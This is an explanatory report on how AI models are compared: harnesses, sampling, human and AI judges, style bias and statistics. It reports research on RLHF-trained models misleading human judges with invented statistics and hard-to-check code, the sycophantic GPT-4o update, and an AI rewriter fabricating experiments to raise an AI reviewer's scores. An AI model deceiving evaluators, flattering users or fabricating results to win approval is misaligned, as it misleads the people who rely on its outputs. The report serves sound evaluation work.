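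Retiring a model can change how the remaining models rank, so a rank is only meaningful together with its date. Singh and colleagues simulated four models in a period when visitors' questions gradually changed. When they removed one model halfway through, the order of the others changed, because the removed model's results still counted but came from the old mix of questions.

### Same model, different harness

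A developer can test the same model that it releases and still choose flattering test conditions. In September 2026, ARC Prize scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

The Standard harness runs every developer's model the same way. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use features its developer designed, in this case OpenAI's software for managing context. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, and the record of a long game can exceed that limit. Software then shortens or drops parts of the record. If it drops the note in which the model worked out what a red square does, the model has to discover the rule again.

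Both scores are accurate, but they measure Astra running with different software. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. Someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's own software may get closer to 99.9%, at least on games like these. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with a rival's result from the Standard harness would be a mistake, because 37 points of Astra's score came from changing the software around it. The dispute about o3 and FrontierMath was hard to resolve partly because OpenAI and Epoch may have used different harnesses.

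Settings can matter nearly as much. Many models now let the user choose how much computing to use on an answer. On Arena's leaderboard for agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 19.1% at its "Max" setting and 13.9% at "High" in the last week of November 2026. Those scores ranked second and eighth, and the gap was far larger than the margins of error could explain. A reader who sees only "Claude Opus 5.5, second place" may buy the model and run it at the cheaper setting.

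Arena shows the setting beside the model's name. It also marks some programming entries "codex-harness", and it has listed one image model separately when another company ran it, because the different hosting could affect the results. Headlines that report a score can easily omit these labels.

The number of attempts is part of the harness too. If a model solves a programming problem 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is

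1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

A developer could report 30% or 83% for the same model. The higher figure is fair for a user who can automatically recognise the correct program, such as by running a set of tests, but 30% is the relevant number for someone who asks once and has to trust the answer.

### One pelican, or the best of several

A reviewer who shows one drawing per model faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a judge marks drawings of pelicans out of 10, and each model's marks have a standard deviation of 1.5. Model A averages one mark higher than model B. If each model draws one pelican, B's will get the higher mark about 32% of the time. With ten drawings each, B's average will be higher about 7% of the time.

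Showing the best of several attempts is worse if the reviewer doesn't treat every model the same way. A reviewer who gets an odd result from a famous model may try again, to be fair to it. If two models are equally good and one gets a single attempt while the other gets five, the best of the five will beat the single attempt 5 times out of 6. This is true however much the attempts vary, because each of the six is equally likely to be the best.

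Giving every model five attempts and showing the best of each removes that bias. But it favors a model that is occasionally brilliant over one that is reliably decent, and it makes both look better than what a user gets from a single request. Ethan Mollick reported that GPT-5 drew about two-thirds of his otters badly, which told readers more than any single otter would have. A reviewer who made three attempts and published only the best would have had a 70% chance of showing a good one, assuming the attempts were independent and the other third of the otters were good.

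The worst rule is to keep trying until a good picture appears. If one drawing in three is good, this takes three attempts on average and always ends with a good picture. The reviewer may not think of this as selection, since the early failures can feel like practice.

### What to record

A reviewer can avoid most of these problems by making a few decisions before seeing any results:

1. Choose the prompts, the settings and the number of attempts, and write them down. Give every model in the comparison the same number.
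2. Record the exact name of the model, the date, the company that ran it, the harness and the amount of computing that the settings allow.
3. Save every attempt in order, including refusals, crashes and blank pictures.
4. Publish all of them. If there is room for only one picture, use the first, or choose one at random, and link to the rest.
5. Run the same prompts again once the public can use the model.

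The exact name matters because a developer can put a new model behind an old label. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier version of the rules, required developers to keep the API for a listed model unchanged while the model stayed on the leaderboard. A reviewer who uses a chat site has no such guarantee. In ChatGPT, the label "GPT-5" covered several models, so even when it was correct, it did not identify which one had produced a drawing. Where possible, it is better to use the API and request a dated version.

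After fixing the number of attempts, a reviewer can still reasonably repeat one that is cut short by a technical failure, such as a connection dropping halfway through a drawing. The reviewer should decide in advance what counts as a technical failure and report any repeat. A complete drawing counts as a result even if it looks strange.

The last step would have been useful to Theo Browne, who said that the released GPT-5 was not the one he had tried. With his original prompts and answers, he could have repeated the tests and shown readers both sets of answers. He would have needed a fair number of answers from each version. If 8 of 10 were good before release and 4 of 10 afterwards, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 17% of the time. With 20 answers from each version, the same proportions would be fairly convincing, because chance would produce such a difference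 only about 2% of the time.

A reviewer with early access can publish the first results on launch day, labeled as preview results, and add results from the released model when they are ready. If the two sets differ, the cause may be an innocent software change or a different model, and the reviewer can ask the developer which it was.

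## Judging outputs by eye

A reviewer who has tested the right model and saved every attempt still has to decide which outputs are good. Some faults are obvious to anyone, such as a pelican with three legs or a bicycle with no pedals. But a summary that misstates one clause of a long contract looks much like an accurate one, and a program that fails only on unusual inputs may run perfectly in a demonstration.

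Judging an output by eye can mislead a reviewer in two ways. The reviewer may accept a wrong answer because it looks right (a false positive), or the output may be good only because the developer specially prepared the model for that prompt, which makes it poor evidence of general ability. More careful judging helps only with false positives, because detecting special preparation usually requires comparing the output with the model's outputs on other prompts.

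### How often judges accept wrong answers

Developers train most chat models partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model to get higher predicted ratings. Since raters can reward only what they notice, this may teach a model to produce outputs that look right even when they are wrong.

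*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In one, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Judges could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Judges had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could run it on their own inputs.

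The judges were 35 fluent readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students with Python experience. They earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. For the reading questions, the researchers tried two kinds of predicted ratings as rewards, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Arena votes. They had too few human ratings of programs to predict ratings for them, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, which was close to how judges had behaved in a pilot study.

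| Task and source of the reward | Judges' decisions that were wrong | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Each arrow points from the result before RLHF to the result after it. Judges' approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the models' correctness barely changed. In the first row, judges became less accurate than a coin toss. Carelessness doesn't explain these results, because judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and tried slightly more tests.

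The judges' comments help explain what fooled them. The trained model invented statistics that sounded authoritative, and it argued for one side throughout, whereas the earlier version sometimes began by defending answer A and finished by defending B. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so judges gave up following the logic and relied on a few tests. In one case, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier version's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

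Time pressure must have contributed. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read one, so in three minutes a judge could only look for the relevant part or trust the argument. But many Arena voters and launch-day reviewers probably spend even less time on each answer.

False positives can also put models in the wrong order. Suppose judges accept 90% of correct answers from either of two models. Model X is right 70% of the time and judges accept 30% of its wrong answers, so its approval rate is 63% + 9% = 72%. Model Y is right 65% of the time but argues more persuasively, and judges accept 48% of its wrong answers, so its approval rate is 58.5% + 16.8%, or about 75%. The less accurate model gets the higher approval rate, and collecting more votes would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

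### The dispute over the cause

A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF produced the effect. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The model that predicted ratings didn't see the passage at all. Under these conditions the trained model could still learn to be persuasive but could hardly learn to answer correctly.

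They then repeated the training based on Arena votes, but used the full passages and a newer model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, so this time the model learned to answer the questions. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but they no longer saw predicted ratings rise while accuracy fell. The programming task had a milder version of the same problem, since about a third of the prompts were cut off. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was intentional, because real judges also work with incomplete information, though Wen and colleagues' paper doesn't mention this.

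Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can reward models for misleading people. They retested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the part with human judges. Their criticism seriously weakens the claim that standard training makes models more misleading, but it does much less to weaken the finding that people accept wrong answers. Even before RLHF, the judges accepted 30% of the wrong programs and more than 40% of the wrong arguments. Those rates come from small models from 2023 and can't be assumed to hold for current ones, which make fewer and different mistakes.

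### Impressions from everyday use

Even experienced users can misjudge what a model does for them, though weeks of use should reveal more than reading one answer. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen programmers worked on large public software projects on which they had an average of five years' experience. Each listed real tasks and forecast how long they would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks, with equal probability, to allow or forbid AI tools.

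Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also predicted savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

On these averages, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it. A programmer who believed that AI had saved 20% would conclude that the task would have taken 149 minutes without it. The trial used the times the programmers reported for each task, so their mistake was about how long the same task would have taken without AI, which they never observed. A reviewer who writes that a new model has doubled their speed is also guessing how long the work would have taken without that model.

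METR started a second study in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut completion times by 18% for the returning group and 4% for the new one. Both confidence intervals included zero, running from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning group and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new one.

By then many programmers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others from taking part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The study therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI helps most. METR thinks the real gains are probably larger than its estimates, but considers the results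 very weak evidence of how much larger.

The belief in a 20% saving was wrong in 2025 but might therefore be about right, or even too low, for the tools of 2026. This doesn't make the original impressions more reliable, because the programmers were just as confident in them when the tools were slowing them down.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers early that year, asking how much more value they created with AI rather than how much faster they worked. The two can differ because a researcher may use AI to build a chart in an hour instead of a week, but may never have thought the interactive chart was worth a week's work. Respondents reported creating 1.4 to 2 times as much value, according to O'Reilly, the technology publisher. No trial exists to compare those answers with, and the earlier trial gives good reason to be cautious about them.

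### Length, formatting and tone

On Arena, where thousands of people judge by eye, statistics can show some of what sways them. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which estimates how models would rank if their answers were alike in length and formatting. It adds a term to the win formula behind the ranking:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ × z))

Here β_A and β_B are the models' scores on a different scale from the published one, z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ measures how strongly that difference moves votes. For length, the calculation starts with

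(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so that proportions matter more than absolute differences. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. The method then rescales the differences so that their effects are comparable, and does the same for the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text.

The computer finds the scores and style effects that together best explain all the votes. If models A and B are compared many times and A wins mainly when its answer is longer, the calculation attributes some of A's wins to length and lowers A's score.

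Length had by far the largest effect, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If these effects are per standard deviation, as is usual with this kind of rescaling, a model whose answer was one standard deviation longer than an equally good model's would win 56% of the votes, equivalent to a lead of about 43 points on Arena's scale. An increase of one standard deviation in all three kinds of formatting would be worth about 13 points.

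Style control moved some models a long way in August 2024, though it left the leader in place. Several models can share a rank:

| Model | Rank on all prompts | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini were small, cheap models that had ranked level with much larger ones. A buyer who cared mainly about content would have had good reason to prefer the adjusted ranking, but style control may also unfairly lower the ranking of models that give thorough answers. An answer may be longer because it explains its reasoning or covers a case that the shorter one missed, and style control can't separate that useful length from padding. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it wanted to run randomised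 trials. Such a trial might show voters the same content at two lengths to isolate the effect of length.

In April 2025 LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone and emojis. An AI model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative, and very negative answers beat them 54% to 46%. LMArena attributed this last result to requests such as "Roast me", where users want to be insulted.

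These percentages probably exaggerate the effect of tone, because they aren't adjusted for length or for the quality of the models that write cheerfully. When the regression included all the factors together, the effect of a very positive tone was 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. The number of emojis had almost no effect. The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick used a lot of emojis and fell in the adjusted ranking, but probably more because its answers were long and enthusiastic.

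None of these adjustments can detect a false positive. If a wrong answer and a right one are equally long, tidy and friendly, style control does not change the votes.

### When the testers were right

In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between its expert testers' impressions and favourable results from users when deciding whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI rolled it out on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it started to restore the previous version.

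OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update. Its automated tests generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, in which a small group of users tries the new version while others keep the old one. Some of the experts who spend time with each model before launch had said the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about tone and style and had not specifically identified sycophancy, which OpenAI's launch checks did not test for. The company released the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

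Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the automated and A/B tests overrule these "vibe checks". OpenAI promised to give the checks more weight and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when its test results look good. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The testers had at least two advantages over the users. They had a written description of how the model should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. They also talked to the model at length, and constant praise probably becomes more noticeable with each answer, while a user rating a single answer may just enjoy it. The fault was also in the model's tone, which an attentive reader can judge without looking anything up, whereas Wen and colleagues' judges had to find false claims about a passage they had no time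 to read. It makes sense to trust an experienced reviewer's impression more on tone than on facts.

One success is weak evidence that vibe checks work in general. OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they objected to half of all updates, ignoring them would usually have been reasonable. Reviewers can check how reliable their own impressions are by writing down a first impression of each new model and comparing it with what careful testing finds a month later.

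### A blind comparison

The model name attached to a text can change how a judge rates it. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), researchers put true and false model names on the same texts and asked AI models to judge them. The name "Claude" raised scores whichever model had written the text, "Gemini" lowered them, and false names moved preferences by up to 50 percentage points. This is only indirect evidence about human reviewers, though the paper notes that it agrees with earlier findings on how a source's reputation affects human readers.

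Hiding the names costs little. A reviewer can compare two models like this:

1. Write down what will count as better, and what matters most, before seeing any outputs.
2. Give both models the same 20 prompts, with the same settings and one attempt each.
3. Have a script or another person remove the models' names, including any mention in the answers themselves, and keep the key.
4. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which output appears first.
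5. Ask two people to pick the better output in each pair without consulting each other.
6. Check the facts or run the code, and let the judges correct their choices.
7. Reveal the names once every choice is final, and publish the criteria with the results.

Written criteria make it harder to invent a reason for a choice afterwards. They should also cover style. If tidy formatting matters to readers, the reviewer can give it a fixed share of the marks. If it doesn't, the reviewer can show both answers as plain text and ask both models for at most 200 words, so that neither can win by writing more.

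A second judge shows how much the verdicts depend on taste. Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between two people's verdicts on the same programs, where 1 would be complete agreement. If two judges disagree about most pairs, the outputs may be equally good or the criteria too vague, and the reviewer should say so instead of announcing a winner. A second judge is less helpful against false positives. If each judge independently accepted 48% of wrong programs, both would accept about 23%. The real figure is likely to be higher, because an invented statistic that fools one judge will often fool the other.

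Running the code is a stronger check if the tests are good enough. If a program fails on 20% of realistic inputs, three random inputs would all miss the fault 51% of the time. The collection that Wen and colleagues used had an average of 34 tests per problem, and that many random inputs would miss the fault about once in 2,000 tries. But people tend to choose easy inputs, and the judges in that experiment often saw wrong programs pass all three to five of their tests. Someone who tests code should include empty lists, very large numbers and badly formed text, or use tests that someone else wrote for the problem. For factual answers, the reviewer can look up a few random claims from each output, starting with quotations and statistics.

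### How many wins are enough

Suppose the judges prefer model A in 15 of the 20 pairs. If the models were equally good, each pair would be like a coin toss, and there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 equally likely ways for 20 tosses to fall. Of these, 21,700 give A 15 or more wins. The chance of such a result is therefore 21,700 / 1,048,576, or about 0.021. The reviewer would have been just as impressed if B had won 15, so the two-sided p-value, which counts lopsided results in either direction, is twice that:

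p = 2 × 0.021 ≈ 0.04

If model A wins 13 out of 20 comparisons with model B, the p-value is 0.26, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore very weak evidence that A is better, even though "A won 13 to 7" sounds decisive in a headline.

A p-value of 0.26 doesn't show that the models are equal either, because 20 pairs have little statistical power. If judges really prefer A 65% of the time, A will reach 15 wins in only about one comparison in four. The reviewer would need roughly 90 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference of that size. A model that wins 75% of the time will reach 15 wins in about 62% of 20-pair comparisons.

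The reviewer has to fix the number of pairs in advance. A reviewer who stops as soon as one model is comfortably ahead will declare a winner too often, for the same reason as one who keeps trying until a good pelican appears. The reviewer also needs a rule for ties. The usual rule is to leave them out, so 11 wins, 4 losses and 5 ties become 11 out of 15, with a p-value of 0.12. Two judges who look at the same 20 pairs don't produce 40 independent results. The simplest solution is to count a pair as a win only if both judges choose the same model, and to treat the rest as ties.

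Testing many models also makes it more likely that some result will be misleading. In ten separate comparisons of equally good models, there is about a 34% chance that either model gets 15 or more wins in at least one comparison. Someone who reviews a new model every week should therefore expect an occasional convincing result to be luck, and should repeat surprising comparisons with new prompts.

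### What blinding misses

Removing a model's name doesn't always hide its identity. Many models have a recognisable style, such as opening with praise or ending with an offer of further help. Their choices can identify them even without any prose. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten AI models each picked 20 story constraints from a list of 200, and repeated the task 30 times. A simple program that compared these selections named the right model 48% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A reviewer who uses the same models every day may identify them just as well from whole answers, perhaps without realising it.

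A judge may also prefer a style without recognising whose it is. Someone who has used one assistant for a year may find its answers clearer just because they are familiar, and hiding the assistant's name doesn't remove that preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that AI judges favoured their own answers about as strongly when the names were hidden as when they were shown.

Blinding also comes too late to correct an unfair choice of prompts. If a reviewer picks 20 tasks they know suit one model, that model will probably win, however carefully the judges work. Reviewers can reduce this bias by taking prompts from the past month's real work or by asking someone with no favourite model to write them.

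The reviewer can at least test whether the names stayed hidden. Before learning the names, each judge guesses which model wrote which answer in every pair. With 20 pairs, chance would produce about 10 correct guesses. If a judge gets 15 or more right, the comparison was probably not blind for that judge, and the reviewer should publish the number of correct guesses beside the result.

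## Using an AI model as the judge

Telling apart two models of similar quality can take about 90 blind comparisons, and ten models make 45 pairs. Comparing every pair would take about 4,050 judgements. At three minutes each, one person would need about 200 hours, while a model judge can finish in an afternoon for a few dollars.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five model judges on 400 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. The judges could answer A, B or tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human verdict most often, 71% of the time, and cost about $0.001 per pair. With the same instructions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 agreed 69.5% of the time and cost about 15 times as much. At those prices, the 4,050 comparisons would cost about $4 with Gemini or $61 with Claude. On 400 pairs, the 1.5-point difference in agreement could easily be chance.

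A model judge also makes a test easier to repeat. A reviewer can save the judge's instructions and reuse them to test next year's models, whereas a human judge's standards may change. This works only while the developer keeps the same judge model available.

### Scoring one output or choosing between two

With a rubric, the judge sees one output and scores it against written criteria. Soumik's rubric has five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, each scored from 1 to 5. With a simpler rubric, the judge decides only whether the answer is correct. The alternative is to show the judge two outputs and ask which is better, as Arena does with its visitors.

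A judge using a rubric scores each model separately, so a reviewer can add a new model without repeating old comparisons. But some judges use only a small part of the scale. In the experiment with story constraints in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, two of the ten judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave at least 81% of their marks on two neighbouring points of a seven-point scale, which makes it hard to tell which output is better. Asking the judge to choose between two outputs forces it to distinguish between them, but doesn't show whether either is any good.

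### Order, length and formatting

To measure bias, Soumik made pairs of answers with the same content, so a fair judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers one kind of answer minus the share in which it prefers the other. If there are no ties, a score of 0.76 means the judge chose one kind 88% of the time.

| Judge | Formatted over plain text | Longer over shorter |
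|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting had the largest effect on most of the AI judges. It might make answers easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of these pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time.

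The longer answers were about 2.8 times the length of the shorter ones. Three judges clearly preferred them, but the small negative scores for Claude and GPT-4o may be due to chance, since there were only 50 pairs. When Soumik made answers incomplete by cutting them short, all five judges usually preferred the complete version. These are all older models, and newer judges may have different preferences.

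The order of the answers hardly mattered, with scores of 0.04 or less. But Soumik measured this with two identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise as a tie. Order may matter more when the answers differ but are about equally good. He cites a benchmark by Bellibatlu (2026) in which eight of nine judges ended up always picking the first answer. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that also handle images, found that they varied widely in how consistent their preferences stayed when the order changed, and that length swayed them even more.

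### Preference for the judge's own answers

A judge may rank its own answers first because they are the best. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* accounts for this by comparing each judge's ranking of its own answers with the other judges' rankings of them. Eight models judged one another's answers to medical questions, and on average each ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Even the judges with some of the weakest answers did this.

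A boost of 1.22 places can change a ranking. The second-best model had an average place of 3.37 and the fifth-best 4.39, so the fifth-best could move into second if it were the only judge. In a panel of eight, one judge's favouritism moves the average by only about 0.15 places.

The size of the bias also depends on how researchers measure it. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers 0.97 places too high, but on the paper's score-based measure, the same judge's bias was only 0.02, with a confidence interval that reached zero. This may be because a tiny preference can move an answer up a whole place when several answers have nearly equal scores.

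The experiment with story constraints found almost no self-preference when judges worked blind. Seven of the ten judges did give their own selections higher marks than those of other models, but these raw marks did not account for differences in quality. Kimi K2.6, for example, favoured its own selections by 1.09 points out of 7, and nearly every other judge also rated them highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge marked, and left out the two judges that barely used the scale, the average preference was 0.003 points. The judges saw only lists of ready-made sentences, so they could not favour a familiar writing style. Part of the self-preference in ordinary answers may therefore be a preference for familiar prose.

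Judges may also favour models from their own family, a group of related models that usually come from one developer. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) compared judges built on Alibaba's Qwen models and found that the judge favoured the other model in nine of the 12 pairings. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies this bias in panels whose judges never score their own outputs, so keeping a model from judging itself may not be enough to prevent it.

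An AI judge can score its own model family slightly higher without changing the ranking. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judged four AI agents that explain the inner workings of models. Each gave the agent built on its own family a slightly higher accuracy score than the other judge did, but both ranked the agents in the same order. The researchers used the lower of the two scores for each example, so neither judge could raise a score alone.

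### Sensitivity to a named author

Real model names can raise or lower a judge's marks, as the experiments with false "Claude" and "Gemini" names showed. The study that used story constraints found that a judge can be swayed even without a name. Each judge scored selections it had rated about equally when blind, this time described either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". The first description earned an average of about 4.9 out of 7 and the second about 4.5, whether or not the description was true. All ten judges gave higher marks to work described as their own.

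A reviewer who automates judging should therefore check exactly what text the judge receives. If a script passes along a file name such as "claude-answer-07", it reveals which model wrote the answer.

### Rewriting papers for an AI reviewer

The most detailed evidence that people can raise a model judge's scores without improving the work comes from scientific publishing, where conferences have begun trying AI reviewers. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested this on 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. An AI model reviewed each paper, and another model then rewrote it in response to that review, for about 25 cents. Nobody ran new experiments. The researchers ran 24 versions of the test, combining four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models.

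Scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every version. A score of 4 means just below the standard for acceptance and 6 means just above it, so the increase is modest but could decide a borderline case.

The study's instructions for rewriting papers asked for missing content as well as clearer writing. The researchers inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point and found mostly changes of style, but one paper had gained an invented experiment with made-up accuracy figures, and another had gained a new theorem without a proof. The study therefore shows that scores can rise without any new research, but not how much of the rise came from style alone.

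In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) tried to separate the two. They used 984 papers submitted to conferences on language technology, with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B as both reviewer and editor. In each of ten rounds, the model reviewed the paper and proposed edits, and a further check rejected the kinds of edit that the rules did not allow. They also had the model review the unedited papers repeatedly, to see how much scores varied without any edits.

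| Instructions to the editor | Score rose | Score fell |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27% | 28% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 22% |
| Based on Baumann and colleagues' instructions | 31% | 25% |
| Fabrication allowed | 36% | 28% |

Only the cosmetic edits raised scores significantly across all the papers, by the strict threshold that Hatzel and colleagues chose. An earlier version of *Review Arcade* reported a significant increase for up to 35% of papers after editing, but 27% gained without any edits. Editing shifted the balance between gains and losses by about 15 percentage points, a real but small effect. The effect was larger among papers that the conferences had rejected, where scores rose for 42% and fell for 19%.

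Hatzel and colleagues adapted Baumann and colleagues' instructions and found that they had no significant effect. This does not directly contradict Baumann and colleagues' result, because Hatzel and colleagues removed the parts that could encourage changes of substance and used a different model and a coarser scale. Neither group asked people to review the edited papers. Some edits may have made the papers clearer, and human reviewers might then have raised their scores too.

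Text inside an answer can change a judge's verdict regardless of the answer's quality. A developer that knows which judge an evaluator uses can also run that judge on many versions of its own model and keep the version that scores highest.

### When the judge makes different errors for different models

A model judge's errors are easier to measure and correct than a human judge's, but like a human, it can rank models wrongly by accepting more of one model's wrong answers. Suppose models A and B each answer 60% of questions correctly. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers from both, but 20% of A's wrong answers and 40% of B's, because B presents its wrong answers more convincingly.

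| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60% × 90% = 54% | 60% × 90% = 54% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% × 20% = 8% | 40% × 40% = 16% |
| Observed score | 62% | 70% |

B leads by eight points through presentation alone.

If people check a sample of the answers, they can estimate s, the share of right answers the judge accepts, and f, the share of wrong answers it accepts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a correction from medical testing:

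true accuracy = (observed score − f) / (s − f)

This gives (62 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 60% for A and (70 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 60% for B, so B's lead disappears. But an evaluator who measures the error rates on A's answers and reuses them for B to save money gets (70 − 20) / (90 − 20), or about 71%, for B. B then appears to lead by 11 points, so the correction has made the comparison worse.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this can happen with real models. He had two judges mark answers by Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro. He measured each judge's quality by s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. In biology, Mistral Large scored 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, while Gemma 4 31B scored 0.18 and 0.53. Both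 judges were worse at recognising errors in Gemma 3's answers, though only one of them is made by Google, so a shared developer cannot be the whole explanation.

In the worse of the two subjects he examined closely, a correction that used the same error rates for every model ranked the models in the wrong order with high confidence. The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because the formula divides by s − f. A one-point error in the observed score becomes a two-point error in the corrected score when s − f is 0.5, and an 11-point error when it is 0.09.

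### Validating a judge

Before relying on a model judge to rank models, an evaluator can test it as follows:

1. Fix the judge's exact version and its instructions, and let it answer "unknown" when it lacks the evidence to decide, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends.
2. Draw a random sample of answers from each model. Have people with the necessary knowledge label them without seeing the model's name or the judge's verdict.
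3. Calculate separately for each model how many right and wrong answers the judge accepts.
4. If the judge chooses between two answers, show it every pair in both orders. Count a win only if it chooses the same answer twice, and otherwise record a tie.
5. Repeat the test with a judge from another developer, preferably one with no model in the comparison, and publish both sets of results.
6. Run the judge several times on the same outputs and report how often its verdict changes.
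7. Where possible, check answers directly, such as by running code or looking up a quotation, and let the result overrule the judge.

The sample has to include enough wrong answers. If each model is wrong 40% of the time, 200 labelled answers per model will include about 80 wrong ones. If the judge accepts 20% of one model's wrong answers and 40% of the other's, the evaluator then has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only 50 labels per model, the chance is about 30%, so finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that the judge treats the two models alike.

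Adding a second AI judge from another developer helps less than one might expect. In Baumann and colleagues' sample of 60 papers, scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated at 0.49, but AI and human scores correlated at only 0.15. The two models may agree because they detect the same real qualities or because they share the same biases, so their agreement can't replace human labels.

Repeat runs matter because the same AI judge can give the same output different scores. Hatzel and colleagues ran four open-weight models as reviewers three times on each paper, with the same instructions. For about 40% of papers, at least one of the three scores differed from the others. The averages over all the papers hardly changed, so this instability is a bigger problem for a verdict on one output than for a score based on hundreds.

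If evaluators have to label answers from every model anyway, the judge may seem unnecessary. But they can use it to make those labels more informative. Fiedler describes a method called PPI++, which starts from the accuracy in the labelled sample and adjusts it:

accuracy = h + λ × (J − j)

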